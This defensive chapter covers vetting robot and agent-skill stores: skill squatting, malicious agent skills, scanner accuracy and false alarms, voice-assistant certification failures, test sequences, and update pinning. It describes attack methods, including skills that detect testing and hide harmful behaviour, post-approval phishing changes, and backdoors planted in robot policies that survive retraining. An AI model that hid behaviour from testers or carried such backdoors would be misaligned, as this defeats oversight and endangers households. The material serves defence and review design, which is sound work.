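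Voice assistants can open the wrong skill when they mishear a name. *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, a 2018 paper by Deepak Kumar and colleagues, tested Alexa on 11,460 recordings of American speakers and found that it consistently misheard certain words in the same way. In a private test environment, requests for 25 of 27 skill names opened a different skill, whose name matched the error, at least once. Some errors were more common among particular groups of speakers, so a store that checks names with a few voices from one region will miss some of them.

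In *Dangerous Skills*, a 2019 study of Amazon's and Google's assistants, Nan Zhang and colleagues showed that a skill with a similar-sounding name, such as "capital won" for the bank Capital One, could receive requests meant for the real one. So could a skill whose name included words that people add out of politeness, such as "please". The team built a detector for confusable names and found risky ones in both companies' stores, despite certification before listing. Both companies acknowledged the findings.

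When a robot chooses skills by itself, as LimX's does, a skill's description can matter more than its name. A skill described as "handle everything at the front door" might run when the family wanted "take in deliveries". A store should reject descriptions that are broader than the skill's manifest, and check whether each new name sounds like one already listed. Before unlocking anything, the host should announce which skill is about to run and who made it.

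### What the package contains

Most skills include software that their developers did not write. The reviewer needs a list of these dependencies, with the exact version and publisher of each. On the agent-skill registries, this list would have exposed most of the known malicious skills. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collected 703 of them and found that 86.3% required a prerequisite with a trustworthy-looking name, which the software agent would then install. Two accounts had published 81% of the 703. A reviewer could have caught most of them without sophisticated tools, by checking who published the prerequisite or noticing hundreds of similar uploads from one account.

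A store should also refuse skills that fetch code or instructions from elsewhere while they run, because the reviewer has not seen everything such a skill will do. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) found that 2.9% of the skills on ClawHub did this, as did 21% of those they had confirmed as malicious. A robot skill that needs a newer grasping model can get it through the store as an update.

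Static scanning means searching a package's files without running them. Simple scanners look for fixed patterns, such as a command that reads saved passwords, and newer ones also use a language model to read the code and instructions. Agent skills need the newer type because their instructions can be harmful even when they contain no harmful code. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that 84% of the weaknesses in malicious skills were in the main instruction file and 8.5% were in program code.

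Scanning is of little use on a learned policy, but the reviewer can still check the file format. Some formats used for neural networks, including Python's widely used pickle, can run code when a program opens the file. Others hold only numbers, so a robot store has no reason to accept formats that can run code.

The comparison with the manifest comes last, because it needs the results of everything before it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SkillProbe*, write $D(s)$ for the capabilities that a skill's documentation declares and $C(s)$ for those in its code. Each capability is a pair: a resource and a type of access to it. The two differences between these sets raise different questions:

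$$C(s) \setminus D(s) \quad \text{(present but undeclared)} \qquad\qquad D(s) \setminus C(s) \quad \text{(declared but unused)}$$

Suppose a skill called "take in deliveries" declares the camera, the arms and the right to unlock the front door, and the reviewer finds code that sends pictures to a server. The pair (network, send) is then in $C$, the capabilities the code uses, but not in $D$, the capabilities the manifest declares, so the developer has to explain the code or remove it. If the manifest also requests the microphone and no code uses it, the skill is over-privileged and the reviewer should strike out the request.

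Mismatches between a skill's manifest and its behaviour are common in honest skills, because developers often forget to declare things, so a mismatch doesn't prove malice. Malicious skills can also match their manifests. Liu and colleagues found no undocumented behaviour in 42 of 157 malicious skills. But a robot store doesn't have to settle the developer's motives at this step. It can send the package back until the manifest is correct, and the host will then enforce the manifest.

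### How many agent skills are malicious

The most careful count comes from Liu and colleagues, who downloaded 98,380 skills in January 2026 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com. Neither registry vetted what it listed. The researchers narrowed the collection down in three steps:

1. Pattern matching, with a language model reading the instructions, flagged 4,287 skills.
2. The team ran all 4,287 in isolated containers stocked with fake passwords, and 762 showed suspicious behaviour.
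3. Two researchers examined each of the 762 separately and confirmed 157 as malicious.

The registries removed all 157. More than half came from a single source that mass-produced imitations of well-known brands.

The true number could be higher or lower than 157. The researchers went back to a sample of 413 of the 4,130 skills that the pattern matching had flagged but the containers had not confirmed. They judged 1.9% of the sample to be missed attacks, which would add about 80 across all 4,130. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 157 again in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, published in November, and upheld only 95. They reclassified 34 as benign and the rest as risky without ill intent or too unclear to call. The share is therefore between 0.1% and 0.25%, if the first step missed little.

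Attackers then arrived in larger numbers, mainly at ClawHub. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at the security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills and, in early February 2026, confirmed that 76 (1.9%) were malicious. They had not had time to check everything their scanner flagged. The Chinese security company Antiy documented a campaign of 1,184 malicious skills on the same registry, according to Guo and colleagues' *MalSkillBench*. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a March report by Cisco that a campaign known as ClawHavoc had planted more than 800 malicious skills, roughly a fifth of the registry. It also describes a compromise that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, reported in June, in which a fake skill with "DeepSeek" in its name led people and agents through a malicious installation.

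These counts overlap, and several come from companies that sell scanners. Still, they consistently show that the share of malicious skills can jump within weeks from about one in 600 to as much as one in five. Robot stores have no comparable count, partly because most list too few skills to measure.

### How well the scanners work

In the same study, Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Four of the six are in use on public registries. The table gives each scanner's best overall result across three language models, or its result with fixed rules alone if it uses no model.

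| Scanner | In use on a registry? | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | Yes | 7.4% | 0% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | Yes | 86.1% | 8.5% |
| skillspector (NVIDIA) | Yes | 94.2% | 22.2% |
| skill-scanner (Cisco) | Yes | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| skillscan-security | No | 85.1% | 50.4% |
| skill-vetter | No | 93.0% | 6.3% |

The best scanner already in use, Cisco's, missed 4.9% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 17.8% of the harmless ones. The best scanner overall, skill-vetter, had about a third as many false alarms, but no registry in the study had adopted it. Reading a skill with a language model cost at most about 55 cents, so price doesn't explain why registries hadn't adopted skill-vetter. More expensive runs were not more accurate. Stronger models than the three tested were available by late 2026 and might do better.

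False alarms mostly came from sensitive operations that the skill needed to do its job. In one case, a scanner blocked a phone-call service for sending its access key back to the company that had issued it. Language-model scanners had often detected the threats they let through, but rated them harmless or too mild to block.

The test skills were not typical, since some of the harmless ones had earlier been labelled malicious and were hard to classify. But warnings are at least as common on ordinary listings. Yang and colleagues collected audit reports for about 85,000 ClawHub skills and found that skillspector advised against installing 45.8% of them. Holzbauer and colleagues examined 2,887 pairs of a flagged skill and the GitHub project containing it. After checking whether the project explained the suspicious behaviour, they still considered only 15 pairs (0.52%) suspicious.

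Detection rates also depend heavily on the test. *MalSkillBench* compared 12 tools, and the best scanner built for skills caught 98.4% of attacks hidden in code but did far worse on attacks written as instructions. The score of VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs, varied by 66 percentage points depending on which malicious skills the researchers used. Ou and colleagues' scanner scored 0.97 on one benchmark and 0.81 on confirmed malicious skills from real registries, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. A store should therefore ask a scanner vendor for results on skills that real attackers published.

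### What the false alarms mean for reviewers

Liu and colleagues counted 157 malicious skills among 98,380. At that rate, a store that receives 10,000 submissions would get about 16 malicious skills and 9,984 harmless ones. A scanner that catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would raise about 15 correct alarms and 499 false ones. Only about 3% of its alarms would be real, even though it classifies 95% of skills correctly.

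In general, if $p$ is the share of submissions that are malicious, $r$ the share of those that the scanner catches and $f$ the share of harmless ones that it flags, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

When $p$ is tiny, the false alarms from the huge harmless group swamp everything else. The same scanner looks very different during a campaign:

| Share of submissions that are malicious | Correct alarms per 10,000 | False alarms per 10,000 | Alarms that are real |
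|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% (Liu and colleagues) | 15 | 499 | 3% |
| 1.9% (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues) | 181 | 490 | 27% |
| 20% (Cisco's figure for ClawHub) | 1,900 | 400 | 83% |

At the rates Yang and colleagues measured, the first row would have 1,777 false alarms with Cisco's scanner and 629 with skill-vetter.

A store therefore shouldn't reject skills automatically on an alarm, because when attacks are rare it would turn away 33 honest developers for each attacker. A person has to review each alarm. At half an hour each, reviewing 514 alarms to find 15 malicious skills takes 257 hours, or more than six working weeks for one person. Reviewers who see one real case in 34 will also be tempted to approve flagged skills without checking them properly, much as phone owners learn to press OK without reading.

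The easiest improvement is to add a second check before a person gets involved. If it made its mistakes independently of the scanner and had the same error rates, requiring both to flag a skill would cut the 499 false alarms to 25 and still catch 14 of the 16 malicious skills. Blocking a skill when either one flags it would raise the false alarms to about 970. SkillProbe blocks a skill if any of its checks flags it, and over 90% of the popular skills it audited failed, which may reflect this stricter rule more than the skills themselves. Real checks are never fully independent, since two scanners that read the same code tend to misjudge the same password request. It helps if the second check uses different evidence, such as the surrounding project or the skill's behaviour when it runs.

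Another option is to raise the threshold for an alarm. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, scanned about 134,000 skills with a deliberately high threshold. People reviewed 359 flagged skills and confirmed 131 as malicious. The paper reports a precision of 83%, but these counts give 36%, or 59% if tools built for attacking others are also counted as malicious. Reviewers could manage the workload even at 36% precision, but a higher threshold also lets more attacks through.

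The permissions a robot skill requests are a better guide than its scanner score to whether it needs human review. A person should read every submission that can unlock a door, stream video or carry knives, even if the scanner flags nothing. A recorded dance with no network access needs review only if it is flagged. Robot stores are still small enough for this. At half a day each, one reviewer could read all of Reachy Mini's 200 or so apps in 100 working days.

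Reviewers also need a written rule for what to reject. Liu's two researchers agreed on 94.5% of cases, yet Yang's team, working from a definition based on intent, overturned 62 of the 157 verdicts. Intent is the wrong test for a robot store because a skill written with good intentions can still do harm, such as a "clear the table" policy that squeezes glasses until they break. Yang and colleagues left these "risky" skills out of their evaluation because the scanners had no category for them.

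## Testing what the skill does

Scanning can show that the "clear the table" package contains no hostile code, but someone has to run the skill to see whether it will squeeze a wine glass until it breaks. Reviewers depend on behavioural tests like this when a developer keeps the code hidden or when the skill is a neural network. Voice assistants are the closest precedent, because Amazon and Google had to judge add-ons whose code they could not see.

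### What voice assistants let through

A voice skill is an add-on for an assistant such as Amazon's Alexa, for example a quiz or a trip planner. Its code usually runs on a server the developer controls. Amazon receives a description, a privacy form and the phrases the skill responds to, so a reviewer who wants to know more has to talk to the skill. *SkillDetective*, a paper on automating such conversations, calls this the only way to learn what a voice skill does. Google's assistant worked in much the same way, and both companies certified each skill before listing it.

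*Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (Cheng, Wilson and colleagues, 2020) reports a 15-month test of the certification process. The researchers submitted 615 skills, each designed to break one of 55 content or privacy rules. Some carried forbidden advertising, and some asked children for their names.

| | Submitted | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, general | 115 | 115 (100%) |
| Amazon, for children | 119 | 119 (100%) |
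| Google, general | 201 | 104 (52%) |
| Google, for children | 180 | 44 (24%) |

Many of these skills should have been easy to catch, because they broke the rule in their first reply. Amazon approved 193 of its 234 on the first attempt. The researchers changed the other 41 to give the forbidden reply only after a customer had opened the skill several times, and Amazon eventually approved them all. Google still rejected 233 skills after the same change.

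Reviewers normally heard fewer than three replies from a skill, which explains why the delay worked so well. They were also inconsistent. Amazon twice rejected a skill containing hate speech, for a different reason each time, then approved it on the third try with the hate speech still in it. Amazon relied heavily on a form that the developer filled in, and a skill usually passed if the developer denied any violation on it. The researchers once used one account to submit 20 skills, each breaking a different rule, in ten minutes, and Amazon approved all 20 that day.

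The team removed the forbidden content as soon as a skill passed and told Amazon and Google what it had found. Amazon replied that it had added certification checks. Google said it would keep improving its processes and paid the researchers a reward for reporting the problems. The team also tested 755 children's skills already in Amazon's store, chosen because they had a privacy policy or poor ratings, and found 31 that broke the rules.

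For *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (2021), Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues collected 90,194 different skills from Amazon's stores in seven countries. Alexa has permissions for data such as a phone number, but a skill can avoid them by asking the customer aloud. The researchers published a skill that did this, and Amazon didn't flag it. They then tested 358 listed skills whose descriptions suggested that they might do the same, and 166 asked for personal data aloud. Amazon also let the team publish skills under the names of Microsoft, Samsung and Ring, but caught an attempt to use Philips. The researchers attributed the inconsistency to different employees checking by hand. Developers could also change the code on their servers after approval.

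Amazon told Threatpost (2021) that it reviews security during certification, monitors live skills, and blocks or quickly deactivates offending ones. Neither study measured that monitoring over a long period, so Amazon may have caught some bad skills later.

Automatic testing can cover far more skills than manual testing. The tool in *SkillExplorer* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2020) talked to 28,904 Amazon skills and 1,897 Google ones, interpreting their questions and generating answers. It found 1,141 skills (3.7%) that asked for private information without following the stores' rules, and 68 that kept listening after the user told them to stop. *SkillDetective* notes that the tool focused on private data and could not interpret recorded audio or pictures, so it would have missed other violations.

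*SkillScanner* (2023) examined source code that developers had made public and found violations in 42 code examples from Amazon's official Alexa accounts. A robot store should test its own examples first, because beginners will copy them.

Both certification programmes have since shrunk or closed. Google ended third-party voice skills on its assistant on 13 June 2023, according to its *Conversational Actions sunset overview*, and 9to5Google reports that the company cited a lack of use. Alexa had about 160,000 skills in 2025, according to Lowpass' *Amazon's Alexa+ plans worry voice developers*, and Amazon still certifies new ones. Amazon's *Submit Alexa Skills for Certification* describes an automatic check that the required fields are complete, followed by a review. But Amazon now builds its new tools for Alexa+, a version of the assistant based on language models, and offers them only to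 selected partners, according to its *Build for Alexa+*.

Working with known companies makes vetting easier, though it gives up the openness that robot stores are aiming for. Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026) lists the lock maker Yale Home and the robot-vacuum makers iRobot and Ecovacs among the first partners for household devices. Amazon's *Alexa+ Add-on Certification Guidelines* (2026) cover areas such as error handling, payments and data privacy, and require that a customer gets "a clear path forward" when something fails. For a robot, that would have to include putting down whatever it is carrying. Amazon's tools also write the tests for the add-ons they generate. A robot store shouldn't copy this, because a tool that gets a task wrong will probably make the same mistake in the test.

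### A test sequence for robot skills

None of the robot stores has described a full test sequence. A sensible one would begin where failures do little harm and let the skill near people only after it has passed the earlier stages.

| Stage | What happens | What to record | What fails the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The skill runs in thousands of generated rooms with different furniture, light, people and pets | The settings of each room, closest distance to each person, contact forces, refused permissions, actions by the safety filter | Contact above the force limit, or any attempt to exceed the manifest |
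| Fault injection | Testers break things on purpose, first in simulation and then on the fenced robot | Time taken to reach a safe state, and where the held object ended up | Moving on old sensor data, or leaving an object somewhere dangerous |
| Fenced robot | The real robot works behind a barrier with padded dummies, and a two-legged one wears a tether that catches it | Measured forces, stopping distances, video, differences from the simulation | A fall, excessive force, or a kind of failure the simulation never produced |
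| Supervised homes | Volunteers use the skill while a trained adult holds a stop button | Every stop and its reason, breakages, complaints from anyone present | An injury, or a stop that prevented one |
| Wider release | A hundred or so owners get the skill first, then more | Number of runs, filter actions, incidents, versions of skill and host | More incidents than a limit set beforehand |

The simulated rooms for "clear the table" should include glass tabletops, low sun through a window, a guest in a wheelchair and a baby crawling under the table. Testers should also move the simulated calendar forward. A family that clears the table twice a day runs the skill 730 times a year, and a simulator can simulate all 730 runs in order. That would expose a skill whose behavior changes after its fifth use, as Cheng's test skills did.

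The simulator is also the only place where testers can safely switch off the safety filter. If the skill hits a simulated child in a third of the runs without the filter, the child's safety depends mostly on the filter, and the developer should improve the skill before anyone relies on the two together.

Fault injection tests how a skill handles events that rarely happen during an ordinary test. The tester freezes the camera picture while the robot carries a pan, makes the gripper slip, cuts the network, refuses a permission or delays messages. If messages arrive half a second late and the arm moves at 0.5 m/s, the hand travels 25 cm before the skill detects that someone has stepped in front of it. A simulator can also test what happens if a family member presses stop at each of the 600 seconds in a ten-minute run.

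Volunteers in the supervised stage, and anyone else who lives in or visits their homes, need to know what the tester records. In the wider release, counts of runs and filter actions are enough for most purposes, so the host shouldn't send pictures unless an owner agrees after an incident.

A hostile skill may try to detect when it is being tested and hide its harmful behaviour. Apps could detect the simulated phone that Google's Bouncer used to test them, and until 2015 Volkswagen's diesel cars cut their emissions when their software detected laboratory conditions. A robot skill could look for unnaturally clean camera pictures or a room with no Wi-Fi. The store should test exactly the package it will ship, with the same connections it would have in a home and no signal that a test is under way. A simulated kitchen may still look different enough from a real one to reveal the test, which is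 one reason to repeat a sample of the runs on real robots in rented flats.

### How far to trust a simulator

Trying a skill in simulation is now easy. With Hugging Face's LeRobot software, a developer can run the same controller for Unitree's G1 in a physics simulator or on the real robot by changing a setting. The skill may still behave differently in a real kitchen, because simulators only approximate friction, liquids, cloth and camera noise. Simulated people are even less realistic, and few of them do things like grab at a plate, as a three-year-old might.

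The gap varies a great deal. In 2018 OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a block to requested positions. The median run reached 50 positions in a row in simulation, the most the researchers counted, and 13 on the real hand. When they trained without randomly varying the simulator's physics and appearance, the median on the real hand was zero.

In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in robot policies using an older method, BadVLA, and their own, INFUSE. They then retrained the policies on clean data and measured how reliably the trigger, an everyday object, made the robot fail.

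| Where they tested | BadVLA | INFUSE |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks | 31.7% | 95.3% |
| SimplerEnv, a simulator that imitates real test set-ups | 39.4% | 91.7% |
| Real robot arm, three tabletop tasks | 36.6% | 79.8% |

INFUSE's success rate was 12 to 16 percentage points higher in the two simulators than on the real arm. BadVLA's was slightly lower than the real rate in one simulator and slightly higher in the other. The real tasks were different from the simulated ones, which may explain some of these differences. In Agarwal's tests of a safety filter, the arm without the filter hit the obstacle about as often in simulation as in reality, but 16 real runs are too few to show whether the rates match.

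A store can measure the gap between simulation and reality for each skill by running the same few hundred scenes in both. If "clear the table" drops a glass in 1% of the simulated runs and 4% of the real ones, the simulator is still useful for finding faults, but nobody should quote its 1% as the skill's failure rate. The store also has to repeat the comparison for each robot model it serves.

### What a clean record proves

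Suppose the skill finishes 1,000 real test runs and nobody gets hurt. If it causes harm with probability $p$ on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ harmless runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 1,000 runs this gives about 0.3%. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the test can't rule out 0.3%. If 25,000 families use the skill twice a day, a 0.3% rate would mean 150 harmful events a day.

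| Harmless runs in a row | 95% upper bound per run | Events a day that the test can't rule out, at 50,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 1,480 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 15 |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | 1 |

A store might accept 15 broken glasses a day among 25,000 homes but not 15 burns, so it should set a separate limit for each kind of harm. The stricter limits take a long time to test. At ten minutes a run, 150,000 runs take 25,000 robot-hours, or about 104 days for ten robots working around the clock. A thousand copies of a simulator running in real time would finish in just over a day, but their result applies only to the simulated world.

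The bound also holds only if the test resembles ordinary use. If a toddler is present in one run out of 100, then 1,000 runs include about ten with a toddler, and ten harmless runs leave an upper bound of 26% on the chance of harm in that situation. Testers should therefore run dangerous situations far more often than they occur in ordinary use. Repeating the same dinner in the same kitchen adds little, since a policy that handles the first dinner will probably handle the rest.

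Resubmission also weakens the test. A skill that harms someone in 0.3% of runs has a 5% chance of completing 1,000 runs without an incident. If the developer can resubmit it unchanged 20 times, the chance that it passes at least once is 64%. Amazon's certification had this weakness, so a robot store should keep a record of every failed attempt and require a longer test after each one.

Near misses in testing are more informative than the absence of accidents. Suppose the filter blocked 40 commands in the 1,000 runs that would each have struck someone, and it misses one such command in 100. The skill would then cause about 0.4 injuries per 1,000 runs, or 20 a day at 50,000 runs a day, even though the test produced none.

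The first wave of a release can supply much of the missing evidence. If a hundred homes use the skill twice a day for 30 days, they produce 6,000 runs, and if all of them are harmless, the bound falls to 0.05%, or 25 events a day. However, these homes are taking part in an experiment, and the store should tell them so.

### Opening a model file safely

A learned policy stored as a pickle file can do damage before anyone tests its behaviour. Opening a hostile pickle file runs its commands with the same rights as the program that opened it, so a reviewer who opens one on an office computer exposes the store itself to attack.

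Pickle files can run code when they are loaded. Formats such as Hugging Face's safetensors avoid this by holding only a short index and the model's numbers. In 2025 PyTorch, the most widely used toolkit for neural networks, changed its default so that it loads only the numbers from pickle files. That year researchers reported that attackers could bypass this safer mode in earlier versions. If a developer has only a pickle file, the store can convert it on an isolated machine. The store should refuse packages that need extra Python files to load the model. These measures do not affect what the policy does once it is running.

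### Backdoors in learned policies

A reviewer can search a program's code for a date check that makes it misbehave on Fridays, but a neural network's learned behavior is encoded in its weights, which can't be searched this way. OpenVLA, an open-source policy that turns camera pictures and instructions into arm movements, has about seven billion weights.

Testing with ordinary scenes doesn't expose a backdoor either. After retraining on clean data, policies with the INFUSE backdoor completed 95.0% of ordinary tasks, against 96.4% for a clean model. Zhou and colleagues score such an attack by how much the trigger reduces success and how little performance drops without it, up to a maximum of 100%:

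$$\text{attack success} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{success with trigger}}{\text{clean model with trigger}}\right) \times \frac{\text{success without trigger}}{\text{clean model without trigger}}$$

In one group of simulated tasks, the backdoored policy succeeded in 2.0% of runs with the trigger and 95.6% without it, while the clean model succeeded in 96.2% and 96.9%. Dividing the backdoored policy's rates by the clean model's gives 0.021 and 0.987, so the formula comes to (1 − 0.021) × 0.987, or 96.6%. Any failed task counts toward this score, whether the robot drops a pan or stops with an empty hand, so a high score doesn't mean that the robot did something dangerous each time.

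Testers can still improve their odds of finding a trigger by varying the objects in each scene. Suppose the trigger is one of 10,000 household objects. If each simulated run contains 20 objects chosen at random, the trigger has about an 86% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 runs. Testers would catch it only if it looks right in the simulator and someone notices the result. Testing is much less likely to find a trigger that needs two particular objects together, because there are about 50 million pairs and the same runs would cover fewer than 0.4% of them.

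In theory, a careful attacker can hide a backdoor so well that testing will not find it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved two results under standard cryptographic assumptions. The first is about testers who can only feed inputs to a model and see its outputs. An attacker can backdoor any model so that no efficient test of this kind finds even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. Finding the trigger without the attacker's secret key is as hard as forging a digital signature. The second result covers certain simple networks, where even testers with all the weights and the training data cannot tell a backdoored model from a clean one.

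The second proof doesn't extend to large robot policies, and nobody has shown such a backdoor in one. The first type of trigger is an exact digital pattern, which camera noise would probably spoil. Most attackers in the software-agent registries used far cruder methods. In practice, a store can report which tests a policy passed, but it can't honestly certify that the policy has no backdoor.

### Detection, retraining and records of origin

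Some backdoors leave signs inside the network while they are active. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, found that a policy is normally more certain about some parts of a camera picture than others, and that with the trigger in view this certainty became almost uniform. Their defence uses the difference in three steps:

1. It calculates a score $R(X)$ for each camera picture $X$ from the network's internal signals. If $R(X)$ exceeds a limit $\tau$, set beforehand from ordinary runs, it treats the picture as suspicious.
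2. It looks for a small region $S$, at most about 6% of the picture, that accounts for the high score. Hiding the right region gives a changed picture $M_S(X)$ with $R(M_S(X)) \le \tau$.
3. It paints over that region using the surroundings and passes the repaired picture to the policy. If no region qualifies, it switches to a fail-safe mode.

The defence needs no examples of the trigger and no retraining. Fu and colleagues tested it on OpenVLA in the simulated LIBERO tasks, with 500 runs per task group. The figures below are for the BadVLA attack, averaged over four task groups.

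| Defence | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97% |
| Compressing the picture | 100% | 96% |
| Adding noise to the picture | 100% | 94% |
| Auditing changes in the weights | 99.9% | 96% |
| TrustVLA | 7% | 97% |

The method suits a robot store because the host runs the policy and can see its internal signals. It works only for triggers that cover a small patch of the image, such as a sticker or an object. A trigger spread over the whole image, or an attacker who knows the defence and trains around it, may get past it. Fu and colleagues say the system should then stop safely, with no guarantee that it can recover the task. The results come from simulation, and a false alarm in a real kitchen could stop the robot while it is carrying something hot.

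Retraining on clean data helped considerably against BadVLA but did little against INFUSE, which puts its backdoor in parts of the network that ordinary retraining barely changes. The INFUSE attacker needs control of the general-purpose model before developers download it, but no access to the developers or their data. An honest developer could therefore pass on the backdoor without knowing it.

Many robot skills will start from such shared models. In Hugging Face's guide for the G1, the developer starts with a ready-made policy called π0.5 and trains it further on a set of recordings. There is no sign that this copy contains a backdoor, but a fault in a popular base model would reach every skill built on it. Attackers could also tamper with shared recordings, such as the dance and martial-arts datasets that RoboStore describes in Unitree's store.

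A store should therefore require a provenance record for each learned policy that lists the base model, the recordings used in training, and who produced them. Each entry needs a cryptographic fingerprint so that the store can detect if someone later swaps a file. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing model files in 2025. A signed record doesn't prove that a policy is clean, since a malicious developer can sign a poisoned one. But when someone discovers a problem with a base model, the store can immediately use the records to find every skill that uses it.

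For high-risk skills, the store could do the training itself, using the developer's recordings and a base model it trusts. This is realistic for short movements, which LimX's tools learn in minutes, but it would cost far more for a policy that grips hundreds of kinds of dishes. Someone could still hide poisoned examples among the recordings, but a reviewer can at least watch them.

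## Updates, recalls and legal responsibility

A reviewer might approve version 1.0 of "clear the table" in March. The approval covers one package, running with one version of the host on the robots the reviewer tested. By June the skill in the family's kitchen may have changed. The developer may have released an update or rewritten the software on a server that the skill uses. The skill may have downloaded a newer gripping model. Another company may have bought the skill, and with it the right to send code to every robot that has it. A change to the host can also make the March tests out of date, for example if the maker raises the arm's "slow" speed from 0.25 to 0.4 m/s.

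### What voice skills did after approval

Amazon can't see changes to the code on a voice skill's server. *Smart Spies* (2019), by the Berlin security consultancy SRLabs, describes apps that the researchers altered after they passed Amazon's and Google's reviews. Some of the altered apps imitated a system message and asked for the user's password. Others kept listening after the user had said stop.

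The news report *SR Labs Demonstrates Phishing and Eavesdropping Attacks* (2019) says that Amazon blocked the skill and said it had added ways to prevent and detect such behaviour. Google removed the researchers' apps and reviewed all the others, which took thousands of them offline for three or four days without warning their developers. SRLabs tested again that December and found that the attacks still worked.

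Lentzsch and colleagues published a trip planner on Alexa that asked for nothing sensitive during certification. Once it was live, they changed the server so that the skill asked for the customer's phone number, supposedly to text the itinerary. This change did not trigger a new review. Amazon told the researchers it was investigating.

In *Alexa, is the skill always safe?*, Le, Zhao and colleagues (2024) altered their own published skills and found that Amazon does check skills after listing them. Eight skills that began asking for irrelevant personal details disappeared from the store within about a week. The checks continued for roughly seven weeks after publication but were intermittent and followed a pattern. Some altered skills went undetected, including one that stayed up for several months until the researchers withdrew it. They also found a customer's complaint that a real bartending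 skill had worked properly at first but later started asking for a phone number.

If a store takes a week to react to a problem with a skill that 25,000 families use twice a day, the skill will run 350,000 times in that time.

Skills can also go wrong without anyone intending it. In *Alexa, Is Dynamic Content Safe?*, McClaran, Walker and colleagues (2025) used a chatbot to talk to 10,407 popular skills and found that 34% had content that could change without resubmission. They inferred this from the conversations and did not track the skills over time. They also describe an Alexa device that suggested a dangerous stunt with a coin and a plug to a ten-year-old girl. Skills that fetch challenges from the internet can repeat whatever is there.

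The rule against skills that fetch code or instructions while they run would close most of this gap on a robot. It would still let a server supply facts, such as when a parcel is due.

### Tying approval to one version

The rule needs a technical check, which could work like this:

1. The developer signs the package. After review, the store records its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if anyone alters a single byte.
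2. The store signs a statement that lists the fingerprint, the robot models and the host versions it approved.
3. The host recalculates the fingerprint before each start and refuses to run anything that doesn't match. Security engineers call this pinning a version.
4. The same check covers libraries and model files.
5. Version numbers only go up. Otherwise an attacker could reinstall an old, properly signed version with a known flaw. To return to older code, the store reissues it under a new number.

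When an update arrives, the store should first compare its permissions with those of the last approved version. If $P_{\text{old}}$ and $P_{\text{new}}$ are the two sets, the additions are

$$P_{\text{new}} \setminus P_{\text{old}}$$

Any comparison of a skill's old and new versions has to include its limits. An update that raises the weight limit of "clear the table" from 1.5 kg to 4 kg leaves the skill's permissions unchanged, but it allows the robot to carry a full casserole dish over a toddler.

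In *Agent Skill Security*, Badhe, Chung and Tiwari (2026) tested a check that compares each update to a software-agent skill with the previous version. They made 100 honest updates, rewritten by a language model, and 100 malicious ones. Comparing publishers, versions, outside software, permissions and tools caught 80 of the malicious updates. The other 20 hid new behaviour in the instructions, so the check also scored how similar the old and new instructions were, with 1 for identical text, and flagged any update that scored below a threshold.

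| Similarity threshold | Malicious updates caught | Honest updates flagged | Review time per 1,000 honest updates, at half an hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 100% | 37% | 185 hours |
| 0.75 | 100% | 12% | 60 hours |
| 0.70 | 100% | 5% | 25 hours |
| 0.65 | 100% | 2% | 10 hours |

The looser thresholds appear to have no drawback only because these attacks were easy to spot. None of the 20 altered instructions scored above 0.46. An attacker who knows the threshold would alter the instructions less.

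Text comparison also doesn't work for a learned policy, because retraining may change nearly all of its weights. The store should run the old and new versions through the same few thousand simulated dinners and examine the ones that ended differently.

Not every update needs a full review. These thresholds would suit a household robot:

| What changed | What the store does |
|---|---|
| Icon, translation, description | Automatic checks, including whether the description still fits the manifest |
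| Program code, with the same permissions | Scan, then repeat the simulated tests |
| A learned policy | Compare both versions in simulation, then on a fenced robot if the skill carries anything hot, sharp or heavy |
| A new permission or a looser limit | Full review, and the owner has to agree again |
| New owner or new signing key | Check the buyer's identity and treat the next version as a new skill |
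| The host's limits or filter | The maker reruns a sample of listed skills |

Security fixes, by contrast, should reach robots quickly. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of connected products, takes a sensible approach. Its recitals say that consumer products should install security updates automatically but let users opt out easily, and that makers should, where feasible, deliver security updates separately from new features. A robot could then install a fix for a network vulnerability overnight but wait for the family's consent before installing a retrained gripping policy.

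Updates, like new skills, should go to a hundred families first, to limit the damage from whatever the review misses. Suppose each family runs a skill twice a day and an update injures someone in one run out of 2,000. That means about 25 injuries a day among 25,000 families, but about one every ten days among the first hundred. The chance of no injury among the first hundred is 37% over ten days and 5% over 30. A behaviour change can wait a month, but a fix for a flaw that criminals are already using has to go out sooner, so it should be small enough to check in a day.

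### What the robot should record

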